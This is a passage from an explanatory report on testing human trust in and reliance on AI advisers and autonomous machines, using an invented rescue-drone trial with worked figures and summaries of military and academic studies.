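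Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, designed an experiment that uses both long and short measures of trust. Participants spend an hour searching houses with two drones and two ground vehicles. They complete an eight-item scale before the search, after 30 minutes and at the end. Every ten minutes they also rate how much they trust each machine, and the team as a whole, to do what it should from then on. About 10, 30 or 50 minutes into the search, they learn that one of the machines has failed, for example by missing a bomb that then killed civilians. In such a design, testers need to schedule one rating just before the failure and another just after it. If both come later, they may miss the initial fall in trust and record only the recovery.

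Testers also have to ask about trust in particular conditions. An operator who trusts the detector in clear air (6 out of 7) but not in smoke (2 out of 7) might answer 4 to a general question, the same as an operator who trusts it moderately everywhere. If the detector is poor in smoke, only the first operator has recognized this.

A trust question must also make clear whom or what it is about. In "Do you trust the system?", "the system" might mean the detector, the drone that carries it, the colleague who maintains it or the rescue service that bought it. Webb and Hunt point out that people who have never used a robot may judge it by their experience of the organisation that provides it. An operator may therefore rate a new drone highly because the fire service has always supplied good equipment.

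Testers cannot safely calculate trust in a team by averaging trust in its members. Suppose an operator rates their trust in one drone at 6 and in another at 2. The operator may trust the pair at 6 if either drone can complete the search alone, but 2 is more reasonable if the search needs both. The average, 4, fits neither case. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) and *From Parts to Whole* (2025) examine how trust in the members relates to trust in the team. Until researchers understand this relationship better, testers should ask about the members and the team separately.

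### Heart rate, skin, gaze, speech and movement

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reviews the alternatives. Sensors can continuously record heart rate, eye movements and *skin response* (sweat-related changes in how well the skin conducts electricity). But the equipment can be expensive and uncomfortable, and the signals also reflect things other than trust.

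A rise in heart rate could reflect either low trust or danger. Webb and Hunt cite a finding that people who trusted an automated agent more had a smaller rise in heart rate when it had an accident, but they also suggest using heart rate to detect how dangerous the environment is.

Eye tracking data are similarly hard to interpret. Webb and Hunt say that people may look at something for longer when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. They also cite a study in which people fixed their gaze more often after a robot had violated their trust. Ficke and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed linked gaze to performance rather than trust.

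Researchers disagree about whether quick responses indicate high or low trust. Webb and Hunt suggest that quick decisions can reflect high trust, because people feel confident in their teammates. In the search experiment, Ficke and colleagues assume that people who answer a machine's messages quickly trust it less, because they are alert for problems. Each assumption may be right for its own task, but a tester who applied one to another task without checking it could mistake high trust for low trust, or the reverse.

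Movement is a newer indicator of trust, useful only for machines that share a space with people. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in an area of about 200 square metres while an ultrasound system tracked everyone's position. The researchers interrupted communication in some runs. Changes in trust, measured with Schaefer's scale before and after the mission, correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that losing trust made people coordinate less well. Poor coordination may instead have reduced trust, or the interruption may have caused both.

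An indicator of trust should meet the same requirements as a questionnaire. Testers can check its sensitivity by varying the detector's accuracy and the danger of the scene separately. If heart rate rises with danger but not with the detector's mistakes, it is measuring stress. Testers should also calibrate the indicator for each person, since some people have a faster pulse or look around more than others. So far, these indicators seem most useful for finding moments that testers should ask about afterwards.

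### Crews of armed robotic vehicles

The US Army combined several of these methods in a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, described in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022). Soldiers sat in an armoured vehicle and controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside, with one operator and one gunner for each robotic vehicle. The researchers used gunnery scores, questionnaires, recordings of the crews' speech and discussions after the exercises.

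The four robotic-vehicle crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to identify and hit its targets. Yet the soldiers did not trust the vehicles. On a scale of 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it 3.50. The average ratings for autonomous capability were 1.43 from operators and 2.00 from gunners.

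The crews did many tasks manually, so their gunnery scores were a poor measure of how well the vehicles worked autonomously. This makes the results less contradictory than they look. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. Low trust may have been the right response, and trying to raise it before fixing the faults would have made the crews less safe.

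The gunners had a poor opinion of the autonomous driving although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators influenced their opinion. This is plausible, so the answers of two people in one vehicle may not be independent. With only eight operators and gunners, the averages are also very uncertain.

The speech analysis counted words about perception, such as "look" and "heard". These made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the words in a typical run but only about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring one. Brewer and colleagues think such words may indicate how well a crew is functioning, and perhaps how much its members trust each other and the machine. The evidence for trust is weak because the analysis covered only four runs, and crews that find more targets naturally talk more about what they see.

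The Army Research Laboratory has since put methods like these into software. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes a first version designed mainly for research on combat vehicles. Researchers choose from ten trust surveys, decide who gets them and when, and send them to a tablet, phone or computer. The software can also analyse who talks to whom, how much each person says and what kinds of words they use. It matches the results to mission events, so a researcher can see, for example, whether trust fell after a vehicle stopped responding. Neubauer and colleagues planned to add physiological and behavioural measures.

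The toolkit cannot make a weak measure stronger, and automatic transcription was still too inaccurate for reliable analysis of what crews said. The toolkit's display shows high trust in green and low trust in red, although Neubauer and colleagues warn that trust can be too high. A crew that completely trusts a faulty vehicle would appear in green. A better display would show trust next to the vehicle's recent performance.

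### Enough trust for the mission

Much research on human-robot teams concerns *trust repair*, such as having a robot apologise or explain itself after a mistake. According to a review that Webb and Hunt cite, apologies work better soon after the mistake, explanations work less well when the mistake was serious, and no method is clearly best.

Webb and Hunt propose a different goal, *trust satisficing*, which means keeping trust high enough for the task at hand. The level required can change even when the operator's trust does not. Suppose an operator's trust in the drone is 4 out of 7. That might be enough for mapping an empty building, which requires a 3, but not for flying close to an injured survivor, which requires a 6. The team can try to raise the operator's trust, or it can reduce the need for trust by giving the operator more control, which Webb and Hunt call *variable autonomy*.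 They also want teams to lower trust when it is too high, for example by warning the operator that the drone is about to enter conditions it handles badly.

Under their plan, people complete a trust survey before the mission, learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and agree on when a human will take over. During the mission, software estimates trust without pop-up questions, using indicators such as how often people override the robot, how close they stand to it and how they move. Afterwards, the team compares these estimates with logs, surveys and interviews, and simulates what might have happened if it had acted differently.

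This approach has an important advantage over repairing trust after every failure, because trust should sometimes fall. If the detector misses a survivor in smoke, the operator should trust it less in smoke. An apology that restored the operator's trust would make the next miss more likely to go unnoticed.

The proposal is still a framework that nobody has tested as a whole. Webb and Hunt do not show how a team would decide that one task needs a 3 and another a 6, and they acknowledge that the indicators need more research. Letting a machine manage people's trust in it is also risky, because software that responds to falling trust with reassurance could make the operator more confident without making the drone more dependable.

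Giving the operator more control avoids that risk but adds to the operator's work, possibly at the busiest moment. This part of the proposal would be the easiest for a rescue service to adopt. Before a mission, the service could use the drone's test results in smoke to decide which of its actions need the operator's approval in those conditions, without having to estimate anyone's trust.

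## Measuring whether people rely on the machine at the right times

The rescue service's second claim was that operators follow the detector's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. To check this, testers have to compare each decision with both the advice and ground truth, because trust ratings cannot establish it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour (a correlation of 0.425).

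*Over-reliance* means accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Within an hour, the same operator can over-rely by marking an image as empty because the detector missed a survivor, and under-rely by dismissing a correct alert as a warm pipe.

### Recording a decision before and after the advice

If the operator and the detector both report a survivor, the operator may have accepted the advice or seen the survivor anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate these possibilities in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by using a procedure from older research on human advisers. Participants judge the case alone, see the advice, and then make a final decision. The researchers measure reliance only where the first judgment and the advice differ, because participants have to choose between the two only in those cases.

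Suppose the testers run the drone trial this way and get the following invented results per 100 images, averaged over the 12 operators:

| Who was right at first | Images | What the operators did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | Kept their answer | 70 |
| Only the operator | 10 | Kept their answer on 6, switched on 4 | 6 |
| Only the detector | 15 | Adopted the advice on 7, kept their answer on 8 | 7 |
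| Neither | 5 | Kept their answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **83** |

The totals match the earlier scores of 80 for the operators, 85 for the detector and 83 for the two together. The table also yields two measures of reliance:

- correct self-reliance = 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent
- correct reliance on the machine = 7 ÷ 15 = 47 per cent

An operator who always chose correctly when the two answers differed would score 100 per cent on both measures and get 95 images right (70 + 10 + 15). The real operators lost 12 of those images, four by abandoning their own right answer and eight by rejecting right advice. They chose correctly in 13 of the 25 disagreements, barely better than chance, and would have got 15 right by always following the detector.

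Across all the images, the operators followed right advice 91 per cent of the time (77 of 85) and wrong advice 60 per cent of the time (9 of 15), so the second claim is true as worded. But most of the difference comes from the 70 images on which they would have given the same answer without the detector. When they disagreed with the detector, they followed right advice 47 per cent of the time and wrong advice 40 per cent of the time. Even with 300 such disagreements across the 12 operators, chance could easily produce a gap that small. The trial therefore offers little evidence that the operators can tell good advice from bad.

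### How agreement can mislead

A simpler measure is the *agreement fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of final decisions that match the system's. In the drone trial, the operators' final decisions match the detector's advice on 86 images (70 + 4 + 7 + 5), and the detector is right on 85. A tester who expects people to follow an 85-per-cent-accurate machine about 85 per cent of the time would conclude that the operators' reliance is well calibrated.

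The match is a coincidence, because the operators accepted wrong advice on nine images and rejected right advice on eight. These errors almost cancel out, so the agreement fraction doesn't reflect the 12 wrong choices. An operator who chose perfectly would agree with the detector on 90 images, including the five that both got wrong, and would look over-reliant.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten counted over-reliance among all cases with wrong advice and under-reliance among all cases with right advice. Another ten used the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, which cover only disagreements. In the drone trial, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions:

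| Cases counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 9 of 15 (60%) | 8 of 85 (9%) |
| Only disagreements | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The operators seem much too ready to accept advice when measured by the first method, but slightly too ready to reject it when measured by the second. The first method counts the five images that both the operator and the detector got wrong as over-reliance, although the detector only confirmed a mistake the operator had already made. It also makes under-reliance look rare by including 70 images on which the operator had no reason to reject the advice.

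The second method is better for studying how operators respond to advice. The first is more useful to a rescue service that wants to know how well operators protect it from the detector's mistakes, because nine of the 15 mistakes got through, whatever the reason.

### What to do when nobody can ask first

Asking operators for a first judgment can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. Operators have to examine the image before they see the advice, which is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. They also then have their own answer to defend. Both effects could make them less likely to accept wrong advice than in a real search, where the alert would appear at once.

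The size of this effect is uncertain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction immediately, while others saw it only after making their own. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion may need to be reconsidered, because the best achievable score differed between the groups.

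Operators in a real search may not have time to give two answers. Testers could instead have them judge the same images without the machine on another day, or use a separate group to learn which images people tend to get wrong. Either method only estimates what a particular operator would have said at that moment, since people do not always judge the same image the same way.

Testers can also plant wrong advice so that there are enough mistakes to study. Schemmer and colleagues chose cases so that their AI, normally 86 per cent accurate, was right only half the time. But people who notice frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be of the real system, so a high rate of planted errors can distort the result.

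### Overriding as error detection

Some measures do not need a first judgment. *Signal detection theory* measures separately how well people distinguish a signal from noise and how readily they report one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal. In the drone trial, overriding the detector amounts to reporting that it is wrong.

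The detector was wrong on 15 images, and the operators overrode it on six of them. These are *hits*, a rate of 40 per cent. It was right on 85 images, and they overrode it on eight. These are *false alarms*, a rate of 9.4 per cent. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion *p* of the curve below it. Then:

- sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.253 − (−1.316) ≈ 1.06
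- criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.253 − 1.316) ≈ 0.78

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes sensitivity as the distance between two overlapping bell curves, one for signal and one for noise. A sensitivity of zero would mean that operators override right and wrong advice equally often. A sensitivity of 1.06 puts the curves' centres about one standard deviation apart, so many cases remain ambiguous. A criterion of zero would mean that operators have no overall tendency to accept or override advice. The positive value here means that they lean towards accepting it.

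If sensitivity is low, operators need better evidence about when the detector is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether such evidence is available in time from whether people notice it. If smoke hides the survivor completely, a second camera might help, but training operators to look harder will not. If operators overlook a visible survivor, training or a less cluttered screen might be enough.

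Designers can change the criterion with instructions or incentives. Telling operators to be more sceptical would make them catch more of the detector's mistakes, but they would also reject more of its right answers. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. In the standard model it is:

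best criterion = ln[(right advice ÷ wrong advice) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed mistake)] ÷ sensitivity

If the two errors are equally serious, the best criterion is ln(85 ÷ 15) ÷ 1.06, or about 1.63. The operators should then override the detector much less often, but they would still get only about 86 images right. To get close to 95, they need to become better at recognising the detector's mistakes, because changing how willing they are to override it is not enough. A criterion of 0.78 would be best if missing one of the detector's mistakes were about two and a half times as serious as a needless override.

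Sensitivity across all the images also has a weakness as a measure of how well people use advice. If the operators ignored the detector and kept all their first answers, they would "override" it in all 25 disagreements, with ten hits and 15 false alarms. Their sensitivity would rise to 1.36, but their score would fall to 80.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and counting a hit when the person follows correct advice. Calculated this way, the operators' sensitivity is about 0.17, close to zero, which would mean they could not tell good advice from bad. Both 1.06 and 0.17 come from the same trial, so testers need to say which version of the measure they are reporting.

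### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definitions treat every wrong choice alike, even when the person and the machine had almost the same chance of being right. They use decision theory to measure how many points people lose by following the machine too often or too rarely, and how many by following it in the wrong cases.

They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the machine's answer. In the drone trial this is 11 of 25, or 44 per cent. The testers then need four scores:

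| Score | How to calculate it | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the better member | 85 |
| Benchmark | Choose correctly in every disagreement | 95 |
| Best score at the operators' reliance level | Follow the detector in 11 disagreements, all of them cases where it is right | 91 |
| Actual score | What the operators did | 83 |

The operators lost four points, from 95 to 91, by relying on the detector too little. They followed it in 44 per cent of disagreements, although it was right in 60 per cent of them. They lost another eight points, from 91 to 83, by following it on the wrong images, which is the *discrimination loss*. Persuading them to accept more advice would address only the smaller loss.

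To make losses comparable across tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest gain over the baseline that choosing between the two answers could produce, which is 10 points here. The losses become 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1 because the operators scored below the baseline.

The benchmark of 95 is probably too high, because it assumes that someone could have known which answer was right for every image. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group, which might mean following the detector in clear air and the operator in smoke. If the detector's mistakes have no recognisable pattern, the best achievable result may be close to 85, and much of the eight-point loss is unavoidable.

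Guo and colleagues used this method to re-examine an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on it slightly, but that this lowered their performance much less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions did.

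In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even ideal use of their judgments would have added little. Guo and colleagues consider that experiment poorly suited to finding synergy. Testers can calculate the baseline and benchmark from a small pilot before recruiting the remaining participants.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may act on a false alert or miss something because no alert appeared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

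Testers can measure this effect by comparing people's accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy on the same cases without advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets. The participants included dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and members of the public trying to spot deepfakes. Their estimates imply that wrong advice lowered accuracy by about five points and right advice raised it by about as much. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so its advice improved accuracy overall.

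The larger problem was that people resisted good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong and they were right. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they stuck to their first judgment too often, perhaps partly because they had already committed themselves to an answer.

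Automation bias can still do harm despite these results, because people may give in to wrong advice in the cases that matter most. In the drone trial, the operators missed four survivors without advice and seven with it. If their first judgments contained the same four misses, at least three of the four right answers they gave up were about survivors they had already spotted. Testers should therefore divide the reliance table by type of error whenever some types are more serious than others.

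### Whether explanations, confidence displays and training help

Many designers hope explanations will help people recognise wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI that uses several kinds of data. Participants saw either one combined piece of advice or separate advice for each kind of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for separate advice.

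But people did not get better at catching mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations had no measurably different effect on how often people followed right advice than on how often they followed wrong advice. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have changed the criterion rather than the sensitivity. Such a change raises the score when the AI is usually right and would lower it when the AI is usually wrong.

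Schemmer and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, the people who saw these words adopted correct advice 39 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the others. They kept their own correct answers about as often, at 69 per cent against 72 per cent for the others.

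This is only modest evidence that explanations help, because the improvement was barely statistically significant. People without explanations could hardly tell good advice from bad, since they followed 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong. People with explanations followed 39 per cent of the right advice and 31 per cent of the wrong. Even with explanations, people were not significantly more accurate with advice than they had been alone.

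Other kinds of explanation involve a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people adopted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they showed only which features had influenced the AI. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these measures would have made the examples look clearly good or clearly bad.

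The results for professionals are no better. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, more than 100 dermatologists judged images of skin lesions, and they were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Across 16 tests of explanations in four datasets, the team found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that many studies found explanations made reliance worse, and argues that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the AI's advice. Many explanations probably fail to help because they describe what influenced the AI without giving people a way to check its answer. If the detector outlines the shape it took for a hand, the operator can look at that part of the image. A message that "temperature and shape suggest a person" gives the operator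 much less to check.

Showing explanations only when people need them may also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that offers supporting explanations when a person's trust is low. Its hypotheses are a sensible standard for success, requiring under-reliance to fall without an equal rise in over-reliance and selective explanations to work better than explaining everything.

Confidence displays seem promising because the confidence shown varies from case to case, but the evidence for them is mixed. If a detector is 95 per cent sure of one alert and 55 per cent sure of another, the operator can see which to check more carefully, provided that the detector's confidence matches its accuracy. Raees and Papangelis, however, list the display of AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect, based on one study, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024)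 describes the benefits of both confidence scores and training as inconsistent.

Training can have opposite effects on different people. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial that helped participants judge their own ability. It improved reliance among people who had overestimated themselves, but could make it worse among those who had underestimated themselves. An average across both groups might therefore show no effect. Testers should ask operators to estimate their own accuracy before the training, then report the results for the two groups separately.

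Raees and Papangelis found better results for cognitive forcing and second opinions. But 20 of their 22 studies used lay people and seven used a simulated AI, so a rescue service would still need to test these methods with its own operators.

Berger and colleagues propose relying less on people's ability to judge advice. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations with the existing data, this beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. The second person agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputed cases where the AI was right, but differed from it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong.

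At those rates, a second operator in the drone trial would choose correctly in about 15 of the 25 disagreements, compared with 13 now. The score would rise from 83 to about 85, which is no higher than the detector's own score, and someone would have to look at a quarter of the images again.

### Tests that leave people no choice

A test can measure reliance only if people are free not to rely on the machine. If the rescue service orders operators to accept every alert, an acceptance rate of 100 per cent shows only that they obey orders. If operators must look at the advice but may reject it, testers can measure whether they follow it, but not whether they would choose to switch the detector on.

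*Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop by ARLIS, a defence research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes how the Pentagon's research agency DARPA repeatedly tried to automate the planning of air operations. The operations centres that the tools were meant for never adopted them. According to anecdotal reports, one of the main reasons was that operators did not understand or trust the plans. A trial that required operators to use the software could have produced good plans without showing that they would not choose to use it.

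People can also lose their freedom to choose without a formal order, such as when they have to justify every override or have only three seconds per image. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people who oversee AI know they may override it, and that employers who measure how much work they get through not let overrides hurt their careers.

In the drone trial, the testers should tell operators that they may reject any advice and give them enough time to check it. They could also add some searches in which operators choose whether to turn the detector on. If the service intends to make the detector compulsory, a compulsory trial still fairly tests how many survivors the team finds, but the testers should report the acceptance rate as compliance.

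## Measuring the gap between what people intend and what the machine does

In the detector trial the machine gave advice and the operator decided, but the drone acts on the operator's orders, so testers have to look for an *intent-action gap*, a difference between what a person wanted done and what the machine did. Suppose the operator wants a second look at two warm spots and tells the drone to "check the east wing again". The drone then repeats its entire route through the wing. It has obeyed the order, so a count of obeyed orders would not reveal the gap.

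### Where an order can go wrong

A gap can open at any of three stages, and it does harm if the operator does not notice it at the fourth stage. Each stage leaves different evidence.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | The operator wants the stairwell searched but marks the corridor beside it | What the operator intended and what the order said |
| Interpretation | The operator correctly marks the stairwell, but the drone's software sets the floor above as its task | The order and the task in the drone's log |
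| Execution | The drone has the right task, but wind pushes it off course and it misses a corner | The task and the flight track |
| Detection | The operator does not see the missed corner until the drone has left | When the mistake became visible and when the operator stepped in |

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described a similar problem in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). His *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants and the actions a device offers, and his *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the device is doing and what the person can tell about it. Expression belongs to the gulf of execution, and detection belongs to the gulf of evaluation. Interpretation and execution, which happen inside the machine, matter more for a drone that plans its own route than for the doors and stoves in Norman's book.

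In the 1990s, researchers studying airline cockpits, notably Nadine Sarter and David Woods, described *automation surprises*, in which pilots set up the flight computer and it later did something they had not expected, often because it had changed mode without their noticing. The computer could be working as its designers intended. The order to bring the Patriot launchers "to ready", which led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, caused a surprise of this kind.

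That case also shows why testers need a rule for assigning a failure to a stage. They could conclude that the officer expressed the order badly or that the system's designers gave "ready" a dangerous meaning. A workable rule is to record the earliest stage at which the evidence no longer matches the intention, which here is expression. Recording that stage does not determine who was at fault, and the best remedy may still be to redesign the machine.

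### Recording and scoring 40 orders

To locate gaps in a trial, the testers need to collect evidence in this order:

1. Before the run, the operator writes down the goal, what should take priority if goals conflict, and the limits that the drone must not cross.
2. After giving each order, but before the drone acts, the operator predicts what it will do.
3. The testers log the order, the machine's reading of it (the task, place and limits that the software derived) and the action, all with times.
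4. Judges who took no part in the run compare the action with the written intention. If the two do not match, the judges find the earliest stage that went wrong.

The operator has to write down the intention before the run because people who have seen a result may misremember what they wanted. Writing it down may also lead them to give clearer orders than they would in a real search. Testers can check for this by leaving out the written statement in some runs and comparing the wording of the orders. The statement will also be incomplete. An operator is unlikely to note that the drone should not hit a rescuer, so the judges should also apply the limits any competent operator would take for granted.

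The machine's interpretation of its orders is the hardest of these records to get. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends *cognitive instrumentation*, which means building tools into the machine to log its sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that lead to a decision. Testers can then tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming and that some AI components may remain hard to understand even with the logs. If an agent has no readable model of its surroundings, testers can have it restate each order before acting, but it may then act on something other than its restatement.

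Suppose that in an invented trial the operators give the drone 40 orders:

| Result | Orders |
|---|---|
| Action matched the intention | 31 |
| Operator misexpressed the order | 3 |
| Drone misread the order | 4 |
| Drone misexecuted the order | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The drone did what the operators wanted on 31 of the 40 orders (77.5 per cent). The operators caught and corrected five of the nine mismatches, so 36 orders (90 per cent) ended as they had wanted. Testers should report both percentages, because a clearer screen might help operators catch more mismatches, which would raise the second figure without making the drone better at following orders.

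The later stages had fewer chances to fail, because an order that the operator has already misexpressed cannot count as misread. The failure rates by stage are therefore:

- expression: 3 of 40 orders, or 7.5 per cent
- interpretation: 4 of the 37 well-expressed orders, or 10.8 per cent
- execution: 2 of the 33 correctly read orders, or 6.1 per cent

Interpretation is the weakest stage. If the developers eliminated misreading, the number of matches would rise from 31 to about 35. Training the operators to phrase their orders better could add at most three matches.

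Because the trial had only nine mismatches, catching five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent, so the trial hardly shows whether operators usually catch mistakes. The four uncorrected mismatches may also differ greatly in importance. One that takes the drone into closed airspace is worse than three that each waste a minute, so testers should describe each uncorrected mismatch as well as count them.

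The testers also need to define "in time". For each mismatch, they can work out when the operator could first have seen it and the last moment when stepping in would have prevented the harm. Suppose the drone turns towards closed airspace that is 20 seconds away. An operator who takes 8 seconds to notice and 5 to redirect it has 7 seconds to spare. If nothing on the screen showed the turn, the operator could not have caught it, and the fault lies in the display. The testers should also count how often operators interrupted the 31 correct actions, because an operator who stops everything will catch every mistake, just as one who overrides all advice will.

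Judges may disagree about what counts as a match. Suppose two judges each mark 31 actions as matches but give the same verdict on only 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. Two judges who handed out 31 matches at random would agree on about 65 per cent (0.775² + 0.225²). *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

That is only moderate agreement, which would suggest that the written intentions were too vague. The testers should publish the level of agreement along with the final score.

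### The records that a real case would need

Investigators can use the same stages after a real disaster to decide which records to look for. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system with AI from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

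To locate the gap, investigators would need a record of what the commanders meant to hit and why, and the target file with the date of each piece of intelligence. They would also need whatever the software displayed or recommended, the target that people approved, and the weapon's aim point and point of impact. To judge whether anyone could have stopped the strike, they would need the warnings, who received them, and how long each person had to respond. If the file described the school as a military building, every later stage could have worked perfectly and the order would still have named a place that was not what the commanders believed they were attacking.

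### Actions that are unexpected but right

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests already requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what a machine will do. The operators' predictions provide the data, as long as they are specific. "It will search the east wing" is nearly always right, so operators should predict something like which room the drone will enter first. Suppose the predictions for the 40 orders turn out as follows:

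| | Action matched the intention | Action did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Operator predicted the action | 26 | 2 |
| Action surprised the operator | 5 | 7 |

The operators correctly predicted 28 of the 40 actions, or 70 per cent. Two of these were actions they did not want, perhaps because the menu offered no way to ask for what they did want. Of the 12 actions that surprised them, seven were wrong and five were right. Surprising actions therefore deserved a closer look, since 58 per cent of them were wrong, against 7 per cent of the others. But an operator who stopped the drone at every surprise would have interrupted five correct actions.

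A US Air Force test pilot makes a similar point in War on the Rocks about *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets designed to work with crewed fighters. Aircrews have learned to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense when software follows fixed rules. The new aircraft carry software agents that look for solutions their operators may not have considered, so their behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". For example, if one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot would barely change the route, while an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. The pilot wants a manual that teaches operators to judge such behaviour on its merits and rates each task by how hard it is for the agent rather than for a person.

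The pilot's experience shows how difficult this is. On the software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot took over and commanded a preplanned heading, partly to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might have caused a collision.

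A machine can surprise its operator without making an error, but the surprise can be dangerous when other people plan their movements around what they expect the machine to do. For example, an unexpected short cut across a patrol area could cause a collision if another aircraft is using the space. Judges should therefore score an action against the operator's written goals and limits rather than against a prediction of what the machine would do, and those limits should include where the machine must be predictable. A rescue operator might let a drone choose any route through an empty wing of a building but require it to announce each move near people. An unexpected route through the empty wing would then not lower the drone's score, but an unannounced move near a rescuer would count as a mismatch even if nobody was hurt.

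Operators also need time to judge whether an unexpected action is a good one. If they have only three seconds, stopping the machine may be the best policy, even though it prevents some good actions. The pilot therefore calls for any calculation of risk to include the operator's available attention.

### Stating priorities formally

Judges can score an action only if the written intention is precise enough. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes a form for intent that both people and software can use. It separates *why* a team is working (the mission), *what* it has to do (the tasks) and *how* it should do them. Earlier systems mostly tried to infer the *what*, but the same task can call for different behaviour. A drone watching an enemy who could detect it might fly fast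 and keep its distance, but one watching a less capable enemy might fly slowly to save fuel.

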